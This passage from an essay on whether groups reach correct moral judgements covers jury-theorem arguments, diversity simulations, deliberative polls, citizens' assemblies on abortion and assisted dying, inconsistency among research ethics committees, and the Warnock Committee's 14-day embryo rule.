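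Independence is just as doubtful. In a secret ballot, nobody's vote influences anyone else's, but the voters may have read the same newspapers or grown up with the same religion. Shared influences like these tend to make people right or wrong about the same questions.

If there is a 30% chance that a common prejudice leads everyone to the wrong answer, the majority will be wrong at least 30% of the time, no matter how many people vote.

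A milder prejudice has much the same effect on large groups. If each voter is right 60% of the time without the prejudice and 40% with it, and the chance of the prejudice is still 30%, then a single voter is right 54% of the time, a majority of eleven about 60%, a majority of 101 about 69%, and a majority of a million 70%. Someone who knew only the 54% figure and assumed the voters were independent would expect a majority of 1,001 to be right more than 99% of the time.

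No group of any size can now reach the foundation's 73% threshold. In the case of hens, the voters may also share a prejudice, since they are all human.

Theorists have responded by dropping Condorcet's optimistic conclusion. In a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann, described in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, voters share evidence and influences that usually help but sometimes mislead them. Larger groups are still more reliable, but their accuracy approaches a limit below 100%. The limit is the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither side. Nobody knows how to estimate those probabilities for a moral question.

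### Authority without much reliability

The philosopher David Estlund rejects the competence assumption and considers the jury theorem "too shaky a basis" for trusting democracy. But in *Democratic Authority* (2008) he argues that a procedure can have authority even if it is far less reliable than Condorcet hoped. If fairness were all that mattered, a country could choose its laws by tossing a coin, which favours nobody. Hardly anyone would accept this, so people must also want a procedure that tends to get things right.

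Estlund argues that a democratic decision can bind people even when it is mistaken, because the procedure does better than chance and better than any alternative that all reasonable people could accept. He compares this to a trial, where a jailer should normally carry out the sentence of a properly conducted court even if the jury made a mistake. Rule by the wisest might produce better decisions, but people could reasonably reject any proposed list of the wise. McGrath raised the same difficulty about recognising moral experts, and Estlund uses it to argue for letting everybody vote.

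Estlund's argument is about when people should comply with a decision, not when they should believe it. The fund's staff could agree to be bound by a vote on hens while the losing side still thought the result was wrong. "Better than chance" is also a low standard for deciding how to spend money. A procedure that is right 52% of the time on yes-or-no questions meets it, but the fund's director needed 53%. With four options, a procedure that is right 30% of the time beats chance but is usually wrong.

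### Does diversity beat ability?

A different argument for large or mixed groups is that people who think differently get stuck in different places. Hong and Page (2004) tested this idea with a simulation in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. They arranged 2,000 points in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem solver searched for high values by checking three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 4 and 11 points, and moving whenever it found a higher value. When one got stuck, the next took over from the same point, and the search ended when no solver in the group could find an improvement.

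With distances of up to 12 points, ten solvers chosen at random reached an average value of 94.5. The ten with the best individual scores reached only 92.6, because they tended to search in similar ways and got stuck in the same places. None of the solvers was bad, however, and in one typical run the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3.

Hong and Page also offered a mathematical theorem, summed up as "diversity trumps ability". In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed that it is false as stated and trivial once corrected. Hong and Page assume that no solver always finds the best point, that whenever one solver is stuck another can improve on its answer, and that several copies of one solver do no better than a single copy. The theorem amounts to little more than the following example. Suppose there are six kinds of solver. Fifty drawn at random will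 almost certainly include all six, and together they always succeed. If we instead draw 10,000 and keep the best fifty, we will almost certainly get fifty copies of the same top solver, which sometimes fails.

Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups, which suggests that the advantage came from randomness. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

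The political theorist Hélène Landemore has used the theorem to defend democracy, arguing that the easiest way to get a diverse group is to include everyone. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that the theorems she relies on assume a certain level of ability and knowledge.

A more basic problem for moral questions is that the simulated solvers, though they look in different places, never disagree about which of two points is higher. The fund's staff could use a varied team like this to find a cheaper way to deliver malaria nets, because everyone would recognise a lower price. But they have no shared measure for comparing a year of a child's life with a year outside a cage for 3,800 hens. It seems plausible that a varied team could still raise questions that a uniform one would miss, but the simulation doesn't test this.

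### Two minutes to agree

If voters discuss the question before voting, their opinions become less independent, because they come to share the same evidence and arguments. But discussion may also make each voter more likely to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann expect that it usually does, though they note that groups can also spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader.

Trials of discussion can test whether people agree more afterwards, know more, or give more correct answers. Researchers can measure agreement by asking people's opinions before and after, and knowledge with a factual quiz. Measuring correctness would require an independent check on the answers.

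Not everyone accepts that agreement and correctness are separate. Arvan's *The Dark Side of Morality* proposes a "Negotiation Model", on which people create moral truths by negotiating compromises. On that view, a group that negotiates properly makes its answer correct. On most other views, including moral realism, the group could still have agreed on a mistake.

Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues ran an experiment with the audience of a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (*Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, 2019). They analysed the answers of 3,288 people, who rated four actions from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable) and said how confident they were. In one story, a couple chose an abortion at 20 weeks. In another, parents hiding from soldiers smothered their crying baby to save the rest of the family. In the third, siblings had sex once, using contraception.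 In the fourth, researchers deleted an apparently self-aware AI program that had asked them not to.

Participants then formed groups of three and had two minutes per story to try to agree on a rating. Afterwards they rated the actions again in private. A second study, with 582 people at a TED conference in Vancouver, used two stories and left out the final private ratings.

In Navajas and colleagues' Buenos Aires data, about 73% of the private ratings given after discussion (9,498 of 13,047) came from people whose group had agreed. They don't report an overall rate of agreement, so this one is inferred from their statistics.

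Groups agreed more often when their initial ratings were close together, when the middle member was confident and the others were less so, and when the middle member's rating was about halfway between the other two. Navajas and colleagues call people who are confident in a moderate view "confident grays" and think they act as mediators. The middle member had the most influence on the group's rating, and had even more when confident.

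That may be a good way to settle a dispute, but lying between two others doesn't make a rating more likely to be correct. Which rating is in the middle depends on who is in the group. With starting ratings of 0, 5 and 10, the middle member pulls the group towards 5, and with 0, 9 and 10, towards 9. Average ratings moved towards the midpoint of the scale in just over 42% of discussions and away from it in 41%.

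Different groups also agreed on very different answers. On abortion, at least a quarter of the groups that agreed chose a rating of 1 or lower, and at least a quarter chose 8 or higher. If the question has one right answer, many of these groups agreed on a wrong one. The audience as a whole did not converge either, and for three of the four stories, private ratings were slightly more spread out after the discussions than before.

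People became more confident, by about half a point on the ten-point scale if their group had agreed and a fifth of a point if it hadn't. The organisers had given them no new information, and nobody had shown that their answers had improved.

The study therefore measured agreement and confidence, not knowledge or correctness. It does show that people can agree more easily than one might fear. People may also underestimate this themselves. *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions* (Niella and Hodges, 2020), a small study, found that pairs who discussed a moral issue face to face reached agreement more often than other people predicted when they imagined such conversations.

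An earlier event provides some indirect evidence about whether discussion leads to correct moral answers. Members of the same team used nearly the same format for factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The average answer from a few small discussion groups was more accurate than the average guess of the whole crowd. Sinhababu's method judges a process by its record on questions we can check, so by that method this result favours discussion.

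The analogy between factual guesses and moral opinions is fairly weak. Factual guesses often err in both directions, which puts the middle guess near the truth. When Francis Galton collected guesses of an ox's weight at a cattle fair in 1906, the middle guess was within 0.8% of the actual weight. Moral opinions may all err in the same direction, and nobody can check them against a measurement afterwards.

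### Deliberative polls

The deliberative poll, designed by the political scientist James Fishkin, gives people much longer than two minutes to think about an issue like abortion. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers, and bring them together for a weekend or so to talk in small groups and question experts, then repeat the survey. A control group answers both surveys without attending, so that researchers can separate the effects of the event from those of the news.

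In 2019 Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care and other national issues. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%. The control group showed no comparable changes.

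These are large shifts on questions with a moral side, such as what a country owes to people who entered it illegally. They show that discussion, together with the briefing and the experts, can bring political opponents closer, but not that the new opinions are better. For example, if the bonds were a good idea, the Democrats' original opinion of them was the better one.

Deliberative polls usually measure factual knowledge as well as opinion, and participants tend to answer more of the factual questions correctly at the end. More knowledge should help with the factual part of a moral dispute, but the fund's staff could all answer every factual question about cages correctly and still disagree about the hens.

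Discussion may also change opinions least on the questions people care about most. In a 2002 poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut, organisers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss a familiar local dispute about expanding an airport, then a less familiar proposal for towns to share tax revenue. The other half discussed the topics in the opposite order. Researchers surveyed everyone between the two discussions, so each half served as a control group for the other. Discussion changed opinions about the airport only slightly, but changed opinions about sharing revenue much more. Abortion and assisted dying are probably more like the airport, since most people have already heard the arguments.

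### Citizens' assemblies

Governments have also asked randomly selected citizens for advice on such questions. France's convention on the end of life met over nine weekends between December 2022 and April 2023. Organisers selected members by lot, with quotas for traits including age, sex, region and education, and 184 people took part. About 76% of those voting supported some form of assisted dying. The convention's report also set out the minority's arguments, and 92% voted to adopt the report. So most of the people who lost the main vote accepted the report as a fair account of the debate, and this kind of agreement may be more useful than agreement on the answer.

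Parliament was more divided. According to Xinhua's *L'Assemblée nationale française adopte définitivement une proposition de loi* (2026), the Senate rejected the bill three times before the National Assembly passed it on 15 July 2026, by 291 votes to 241 with 29 abstentions. Under the law, adults may request help to die if they have a serious and incurable illness at an advanced stage, have suffering that treatment can't relieve or that they find unbearable, and can make a free and informed choice. A doctor decides after consulting a panel of professionals, and the patient then has at least two days to reflect before confirming the request.

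The Constitutional Council upheld the law on 14 August with some reservations, as reported in RTL's *Une forme d'assistance au suicide sous conditions* (2026), and the government published it five days later. In *Lois sur la fin de vie* (2026), Lombard expects it to take effect in 2027.

The convention's members had months to study the subject and no voters to please, which are reasons to take their view seriously. But senators had access to the same arguments, and a majority voted the other way. To decide which body was more likely to be right, we would have to judge how each reached its answer.

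Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 ordinary members and a judge as chair. A polling company recruited the members to match the population by age, sex, social class and region. Over five weekends in 2016 and 2017 they considered the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a fetus the same right to life as the pregnant woman and so prevented parliament from allowing most abortions. In the final ballots, 87% voted against keeping the amendment as it was. On a separate question, 64% voted that abortion should be legal without the woman having to give a reason, and most of them favoured a limit of 12 or 22 weeks of pregnancy.

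In May 2018, 66% of voters in a referendum chose to remove the amendment, and since January 2019 Irish law has allowed abortion on request up to 12 weeks. The assembly's recommendations were quite close to what the public later accepted, and many politicians had not expected either result. This suggests that the assembly's members were a reasonable sample of the Irish public. But neither the Irish assembly nor the French convention was set up as an experiment, so it is hard to tell how much the discussions changed anyone's mind.

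The referendum can't confirm that the assembly was right, because Irish voters had put the amendment into the constitution in 1983, when 67% voted for it. If the amendment was equally right or wrong in both years, one of these large majorities was mistaken, and an average of almost exactly 50% of voters chose correctly across the two referendums, whichever side was right.

The voters of 2018 did have 35 more years of evidence about the amendment's effects, including the death in 2012 of Savita Halappanavar, whom a hospital had refused an abortion during a miscarriage. What they knew is a good reason to give the second vote more weight, but the size of the majority adds very little to that reason.

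## Ethics committees given the same case

Research ethics committees decide moral questions every month, while a citizens' assembly usually considers one question and then disbands. In some countries, dozens of these committees follow the same rules. Sometimes several of them review the same application separately, so researchers can compare their answers.

A research ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board) decides whether researchers may conduct a study on people. Its members read the study plan, the information sheet for participants and the consent form. They ask whether the risks are reasonable given what the study could find out, and whether participants will understand what they are agreeing to.

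In England, the Health Research Authority oversaw 67 of these committees in 2017. Each has up to 18 members, some from medicine or research and others lay people, and considers about six studies at a monthly four-hour meeting. A committee can give a favourable or unfavourable opinion, but more often it gives a provisional one, with a list of changes or questions for the researchers to address first.

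Normally only one committee reviews each study, so nobody learns what another would have decided. A few times a year, though, the Authority sends one real application to around twenty committees, an exercise it calls Shared Ethical Debate. The committees follow the same procedures and use the same template for their minutes, so different rules can't explain much of the variation in their answers.

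### Three shared applications

*Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analysed the minutes from two of these exercises. In the first, 15 committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary tract infections. They made 315 comments, which Trace and Kolstoe sorted into 130 themes. Only eight themes came up in more than half of the committees. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one. It wasn't clear from the minutes why some rejected the trial while others only asked for changes.

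Some of the differences were more legal than moral. For example, committees disagreed about what counts as "storage" of human tissue under British law.

In the second exercise, 20 committees considered a study of "safer sleep boxes" for newborns who sleep alongside their parents. They raised 87 themes, 14 of which came up in at least half the committees. Fifteen committees gave a provisional opinion. Five gave an unfavourable one, either on safety grounds or because the study would include vulnerable young mothers. Other committees thought the research needed to include these mothers. The committees seem to have drawn opposite moral conclusions from the same fact.

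Both exercises probably made the committees look stricter than they are. None of the 35 opinions was favourable, whereas *Can an ethics officer role reduce delays in research ethics approval?* reports that 26–33% were favourable in the two groups of English committees it compared. Unlike in a normal review, the committees couldn't question the researchers, and they knew it was an exercise. Trace and Kolstoe suspect that some committees overcompensated, while others had strangely little to say.

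A third test avoided most of these problems. In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent one application to 12 committees whose members didn't know that anyone else was reviewing it. The Authority had asked 88 committees to take part at some point in a blind test, and 27 agreed. The researchers answered each committee's questions and gave all of them the same information.

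The application was for a trial in premature babies, who often need blood transfusions. Some hospitals stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is better at preventing a serious gut disease. The trial would randomly assign babies to one practice or the other. Staff would explain this to the parents and enrol the baby unless the parents opted out.

Nine committees eventually approved the trial, and three rejected it because of the opt-out consent. One of the three accepted that this kind of consent was sometimes justified, but not here. Another said that since there was time to ask the parents, the researchers should ask them. The third called the procedure "recruitment without consent". A fourth committee had also objected at first, saying that opting out always involves "a subtle push towards taking part", but it changed its mind after the researchers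 sent more evidence.

Committees with specialist knowledge also disagreed. Six of the 12 had particular expertise in research on children, and one of those six rejected the trial, compared with two of the other six. These numbers are too small to show whether expertise made a difference.

### The consistency score

Trace and Kolstoe proposed a score for how closely a committee's concerns match those of other committees. They call a theme a "top theme" if about half or more of the committees raised it. A committee's score is the fraction of its themes that are top themes. One committee in the herbal exercise raised nine themes, four of them top themes, so it scored 4/9, or 0.44.

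The average scores were 0.23 for the herbal trial, 0.35 for the sleep boxes and 0.32 for the premature babies. This means 65% to 77% of the themes a typical committee raised were ones most other committees didn't mention. Only one of the 47 sets of minutes scored above 0.5.

Trace and Kolstoe conclude that committees probably spend much of their time on less significant issues. That fits the herbal exercise, where most of the rarer themes were administrative, such as corrections to the information sheet. But a theme can also be rare because only one committee noticed the issue, so a committee that was alone in noticing a real danger to patients would get a lower score for it.

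The score also favours committees that raise few themes. In the sleep-box exercise, one committee raised 13 of the 14 top themes, along with 30 others, and scored 0.30. Another raised only seven of the top themes, along with nine others, and scored 0.44. If the top themes are the ones that matter, the first committee was more thorough.

The score also ignores what the committees said about each theme, so they could all score a perfect 1 and still reach opposite conclusions. This is a more serious problem for anyone interested in their moral judgement. All 12 committees mentioned opt-out consent in the trial of premature babies, so it counted as a top theme and raised every committee's score, even though it was the issue that divided them.

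### How often would two committees agree?

The opinions themselves are a more direct measure. Fifteen committees make 105 pairs. Nine committees gave a provisional opinion and six an unfavourable one, so 36 pairs agreed on a provisional opinion and 15 on an unfavourable one. If the herbal researchers had asked two of these committees at random, the chance of getting the same opinion from both would have been 51/105, or about 49%. The same calculation gives 61% for the sleep boxes and 59% for the premature babies.

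| Study | Opinions | Average consistency score | Chance that two committees agree | Highest possible share of committees that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbal medicine | 9 provisional, 6 unfavourable | 0.23 | 49% | 60% |
| Sleep boxes | 15 provisional, 5 unfavourable | 0.35 | 61% | 75% |
| Premature babies | 9 favourable, 3 unfavourable | 0.32 | 59% | 75% |

The last column gives the consistency bound for each application. If each application deserved exactly one of the two opinions, at most 60% of the committees were right about the herbal trial, and at most 75% about each of the others. If the majority was wrong each time, 40% were right about the herbal trial and 25% about each of the others.

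The bound does not apply if more than one opinion was acceptable, which is quite plausible for the first two exercises. "Provisional" means the study can't go ahead yet, and "unfavourable" means it can't go ahead as submitted. Two committees could have the same worries about the herbal trial and differ only over whether the researchers should fix this application or start again.

The split over premature babies is harder to explain away, because those opinions were final. Nine committees decided that the trial could enrol babies without their parents' active agreement, and three decided that it couldn't. Someone could still deny that the question has a single right answer. Rosenfeld (2020) says in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that a committee's first task is to judge whether the balance of risks and benefits is good enough for people to be offered the choice of taking part. Perhaps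 reasonable people can set that threshold at slightly different levels, in which case a study close to it could deserve either opinion.

The outcome depends on which committee reviews the study. Gale and colleagues suggest that researchers who believe a rejection is unjustified should resubmit to another committee with a detailed defence. Their trial had a 95% chance of at least one approval from two of these 12 committees chosen at random. But resubmitting also helps bad studies. If only three of the 12 committees would approve a study, its chance of approval rises from 25% with one committee to 45% with two.

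### Verdicts and reasons

Trace and Kolstoe note that several earlier studies found committees fairly consistent in their opinions but often inconsistent in their reasons. The finding of consistent opinions seems at odds with agreement rates of 49–61%. This may be because the three shared applications were unusually contentious, or because committees give one particular opinion so often that they would frequently agree by chance.

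We can check the second explanation against a small English study. *Consistency in Research Ethics Committee decision-making*, by Angell, Sutton and colleagues, reports that three committees each reviewed the same 18 applications between February 2004 and February 2005. All three gave the same opinion on 11 applications, two of the three agreed on six, and all three differed on one.

Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because 42 of the 54 opinions were provisional. If the committees had given opinions at random in the same proportions, any two would have agreed about 66% of the time. They actually agreed about 76% of the time (counting the one favourable opinion as provisional, as Angell and colleagues did). That is about 29% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, or a kappa of 0.29. This estimate is very uncertain because there were so few applications, and its 95% confidence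 interval runs from slightly below zero (worse than chance) to 0.73.

If each of the 18 applications had one right opinion, the committees could have been right at most 46 times out of 54, or 85% of the time, which is a looser limit than any in the table. But "provisional" can also hide disagreements. In the trial of premature babies, one committee's initial demands included changing to opt-in consent, and another's included a form for parents to keep if they opted out. Both committees asked for changes, but only the first objected to opt-out consent itself.

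*Is 'inconsistency' in research ethics committee decision-making really a problem?* (2007) covers 54 letters about 18 applications to three committees, in which informed consent was the most common type of ethical problem. Angell and colleagues point out that some differences between committees may come from carelessness or conflicts of interest, and others from moral judgements on which people can reasonably differ. They want to eliminate the first kind, but say the second may be unavoidable or even desirable. We can't tell the two kinds apart by counting opinions, so the committees' reasons matter as much as their opinions.

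### Asking the parents

Part of the dispute about opt-out consent was factual, and researchers have since collected some of the facts. *Parent and practitioner experiences of opt-out consent in neonatal intensive care* (Mitchell, Andrzejewska and colleagues, 2025) examined a later trial that also used opt-out consent. The trial compared routinely measuring the stomach contents of premature babies with not measuring them. Across four British hospital units, 86 parents and 167 staff answered questionnaires or joined interviews or group discussions.

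Most parents and staff found opt-out consent acceptable for a low-risk trial like this one, and 82% of the parents who filled in the questionnaire said staff approached them at a convenient time. But some mothers said staff approached them during labour or within hours of the birth, when they were in no state to think about research. Only 21% of parents noticed the large posters about the trial, and one mother thought she had opted in.

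In practice, some staff asked parents for a verbal yes, which is closer to opting in. *Challenges of a simplified opt-out consent process* reports that this also happened in the trial the 12 committees had reviewed. So the committees had disagreed about a procedure that some staff then didn't follow as written.

This evidence counts against the prediction that parents would resent opt-out consent, but it supports the worry that some wouldn't realise they had a choice. It can't settle the objection that the procedure is recruitment without consent, because people may be content with an arrangement they haven't really agreed to. None of the 15 parents Mitchell and colleagues interviewed had opted out, so the interviews may also have missed the least happy parents.

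### One protocol in 18 countries

Timmers, van Dijck and colleagues (2020) describe a similar but larger test in *How do 66 European institutional review boards approve one protocol*. They followed a single study of traumatic brain injury through ethical review at 66 hospitals in 18 countries. Doctors in the study would record what happened to patients and collect scans and blood samples, but wouldn't test a treatment.

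No committee rejected the study, but the time from application to approval ranged from one day in Serbia and Romania to 535 days at one British hospital, with a median of 114 days. The main review took one round in eight countries, two rounds in six, and three rounds in four. The committees also disagreed about what kind of study it was. Those in 14 countries considered it observational, those in France and Hungary considered it an intervention, and those in Serbia and the Netherlands placed it between the two.

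The committees were probably right to approve a study this mild, but they didn't make 66 independent judgements. Five countries each used one central approval for all their participating hospitals, 16 in total. A committee with doubts could also ask for another round of answers instead of approving or rejecting the study straight away. Committees may also agree much more about ordinary studies than about opt-out consent or herbal medicine.

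### Measuring a good committee

Regulators would like to know which committees do their job well, but Pittelkow and Strech (2025), in *Resources to aid ethical review of clinical studies*, say that there are no established measures of committees' quality or effectiveness. They searched the websites of 31 organisations for templates, checklists and other guidance, and sorted the 233 items they found under a list of 35 points for a committee to check. Participant information and consent had 76 items, while the last point, whether the study is ethically justifiable, had none. The search wasn't meant to be exhaustive, but it is easy to see why somebody can write a template for a consent form and not for judging whether a study is justifiable.

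American regulators have the same problem. OHRP and FDA's *On Differing Approaches to Measuring and Ensuring IRB Effectiveness* (2024) summarises a 2024 workshop where an official said that there were no validated measures of how well committees protect participants. Congress's audit office had suggested several approaches, including mock applications. A mock application could contain a deliberate flaw, such as a risk missing from the consent form, and the organisers could count how many committees found it. This would test committees against a known answer, but only on questions where everyone already agrees what counts as a flaw.

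*Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) argues that studies of consistency, staffing and review times can't show whether committees are effective unless researchers also collect data on participants' welfare and rights. But Luke Gelinas, who chairs a review board, told the workshop that harms to participants are a poor guide to how well a committee reviewed a study, because they also depend on luck. Rosenfeld adds that a committee's job is to make sure risks are justified, not to eliminate them. A committee that rejected every application would prevent all harm to participants, but patients would never get the treatments that the research might have found.

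Data on harms from many studies could show that a committee regularly underestimates some risk, which would be a factual mistake, but they wouldn't show how much risk a participant should be allowed to take for other people's benefit.

The World Health Organization assesses how ethics committees are set up and run. *A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* (Coleman, Khadem and colleagues, 2025) describes its 48 indicators, which cover national laws, individual committees and research institutions. For instance, an assessor checks whether a committee includes people who aren't scientists, whether it has enough time to discuss each study, and whether its funding gives it an incentive to approve or reject particular studies. Assessors look at what committees do in practice as well as at their written policies.

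Coleman and colleagues say that the tool takes existing international guidelines "as a given" and is meant to show whether people are following them. So it mostly measures compliance, along with some conditions that make good judgement more likely. This is a process standard, like Schaefer and Savulescu's list of capacities. All 12 committees that reviewed the trial involving premature babies could have met every applicable indicator and still have split nine to three. If the guidelines contained a moral mistake, the tool would rate a committee higher for following them.

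Other recent work also examines factors surrounding committees' decisions. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covered 38 studies and found little evidence about which members or training make a committee effective. It also cites several researchers who observed that committees do very little ethical analysis beyond weighing risks against benefits, and spend much of their time on regulations and documents for participants.

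Three studies from 2026 have the same limitation. *Ethics review of multi-centre trials in India* reports that 45% of researchers and 51% of committee members rated committees as very effective, but this is only their opinion. In *COVID-19 and ethics in action*, which covers African committees, 90% of chairs said their committee was accredited, though only 70% named the accrediting organisation. *Effectiveness of a structured teaching program for the improvement of knowledge*, on committees in Nepal, assesses training by what members know afterwards rather than by how they decide.

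Rosenfeld thinks committees should at least be consistent with their own past decisions, but warns that "inappropriately consistent decisions are as troubling as arbitrarily inconsistent decisions". He also wants committees to publish and defend their reasons, especially on new kinds of research. The three committees that rejected opt-out consent and the nine that accepted it never had to answer one another. If they had, the next committee to face the question could have started from the best arguments on each side.

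## Commissions and health bodies that agreed on practice but not on principle

Research ethics committees mostly apply rules that others wrote. When a new kind of research or treatment raises a moral question those rules don't cover, governments often appoint a commission to advise them. Its members, like the public, tend to disagree about the deepest moral issues, but the government still needs an answer. Some well-known commissions recommended what to do without settling the underlying moral question.

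### The Warnock Committee

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In IVF, doctors fertilise eggs outside the body, often creating more embryos than they can use. Scientists wanted to study the spare ones. The only regulation of such research was voluntary, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. A minister told Parliament that the members included doctors, lawyers, scientists, social workers and a theologian (Hansard, 1984).

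The committee received conflicting advice. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, examined 97 submissions from organisations that commented on embryo research and found that 33 supported the research, 36 opposed it, and 28 took no clear position. The Catholic bishops considered an embryo "a human being with potential" from conception. The Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis thought that an embryo's value might rise gradually, from zero at conception to "infinity" at birth.

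In its 1984 report, the committee declined to say when life or personhood begins and instead considered how people ought to treat embryos. All members agreed that the law should give embryos some protection. Most thought the law could still allow useful research on them, provided that scientists had a licence and stopped within 14 days of fertilisation.

Three of the 16 members opposed any research that would destroy an embryo. They thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then deliberately destroy it. Seven members opposed creating embryos specially for research, so the recommendation to allow this passed by only two votes. Warnock wrote two years later that even members who agreed on a recommendation often had different moral reasons for it.

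### Why 14 days?

At around 14 days, the embryo develops the primitive streak, a faint line of cells that is the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord. *Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* explains that this is also about the last point at which an embryo can split into twins or merge with another embryo. Before then, it isn't settled how many individuals the embryo will become. The committee also considered when an embryo might begin to feel pain, which requires a nervous system.

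The philosopher John Harris objected that the streak is irrelevant because it shows only how many people an embryo might become. If embryos matter because they could become people, they have that potential on day 10 as much as on day 20.

The committee also had practical reasons for a fixed number. Its members wanted a precise limit to calm public anxiety, and inspectors needed one they could enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) recalls Warnock's remark that "everyone can count up to 14". Other numbers would have been just as easy to count, including the 21 days that two medical bodies had suggested.

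According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025), the committee never claimed that an embryo acquires moral status on day 14. The limit was a compromise that allowed some research while acknowledging how strongly people felt about it. The rabbis later accepted this reasoning in their response to the report, saying that even arbitrary limits are sometimes appropriate.

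### From report to law

In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from the MP Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research. Opponents used up the time available for debate, and the bill never became law. In April 1990 the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of that year made it a crime to keep an embryo alive in a laboratory after 14 days or after the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first.

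Of the MPs who voted in 1985, 78% opposed embryo research, and 65% of those who voted in 1990 supported it. As with Ireland's two referendums on abortion, the two majorities can't both have been right unless the right answer changed. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the shift in votes to scientists who campaigned together while their religious opponents became divided. MPs did learn more about the medical benefits in those five years, which is a better reason to change their minds than lobbying. But we can't tell from this history how much of the shift came from better information and how much from better lobbying.

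After the report appeared, some organisations moved in opposite directions on embryo research. The Royal College of General Practitioners went from opposing it to a more neutral position. The Baptist Union and the Presbyterian Church in Ireland had both accepted research that might benefit the particular embryo, but they now rejected all of it.

The limit nonetheless spread widely. A US government advisory board had proposed it in 1979, five years before Warnock, but the Baker Institute (2022) notes that it never became US law. By 2018, almost every country with regulations specifically permitting embryo research used some version of the limit, according to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*. Appleby and Bredenoord (2018), in *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, call it "a shining example" of policy developed by consensus across disciplines. Progress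 Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock* quotes with approval a British health minister who said that the limit had "stood the test of time".

For most of that time, though, the test was easy. In 1990 nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for much more than a week. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that two teams first managed 12 to 13 days in 2016. Scientists therefore gave up very little by accepting the limit. The British Humanist Association had predicted something like this in 1985, when it argued that any time limit would either obstruct legitimate research or forbid something that was impossible anyway.

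### The limit in 2026

Once the limit began to matter, scientists and regulators started asking to change it. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended 28 days, according to Bristows' *Human embryo research*. Britain's regulator, the HFEA, recommended the same limit, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. The International Society for Stem Cell Research has favoured case-by-case review since 2021.

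On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics finished the largest review of the British limit since it became law, and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The longer period would let researchers study how the first organs form and the closing of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for each project, and the regulator would enforce it. The legal limit is still 14 days, and only Parliament can change it.

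In choosing day 14, the committee was balancing respect for embryos against the benefits of research. On that view, the limit can reasonably move when research after day 14 becomes possible and useful. Better laboratory techniques would be no reason to move it if day 14 had marked the point at which an embryo becomes a person. In 2017, though, the Nuffield Council saw no strong case for a change.

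The ethicist Anna Smajdor is more suspicious. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she asks whether the limit was ever a moral constraint or just a symbol of what the public would accept. She also points out that the public hears about the benefits of embryo research from the scientists who want the extension, and that scientists have exaggerated those benefits in the past. In the same collection, Norah Fogarty, a researcher at King's College London, praises the Nuffield Council for consulting widely, including through a citizens' summit of 110 people.

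Smajdor's point about who supplies the information seems important, because even a perfectly representative citizens' assembly can give too much weight to a cure that is never developed.

### Did the committee really leave the question open?

A law that lets scientists destroy a ten-day-old embryo is seriously wrong if that embryo is a person. So the committee rejected one answer to the question it said it was leaving open. Hammond-Browning thinks the majority implicitly adopted the view that an embryo's moral importance grows as it develops. Only the rabbis' submission had stated this view so clearly.

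LIFE, an anti-abortion group, called the committee's approach absurd, arguing that nobody can know how to treat something without knowing what it is. Hammond-Browning replies that the law had long protected fetuses without defining their moral status. This is a good reply to the general claim, since people often agree on how to treat something without agreeing on what it is, as when a family looks after a grandmother's grave. But the reply doesn't show that the committee chose the right treatment.

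A group of anti-abortion lawyers had a stronger argument. They said that if there is doubt about when human life begins, the law should protect embryos from conception, to be safe. That would be convincing if a ban did no harm, but it would also have ended research that might help infertile couples or prevent disease. Whether to take the risk depends on how likely it is that an embryo is a person, how bad it would be to destroy one, and how much good the research would do. The committee didn't estimate how likely it is that an embryo is a person, so nobody can check whether its answer was good enough given its own beliefs.

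Leaving the question open had a practical advantage. If the committee had declared that embryos are people from conception, it would have cast doubt on Britain's abortion law. If it had said they have no moral status before birth, there would have been little reason for a time limit on abortion. Hammond-Browning doubts that the members could have agreed on either statement, or that the report would have appeared if they had needed to.

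### The National Commission

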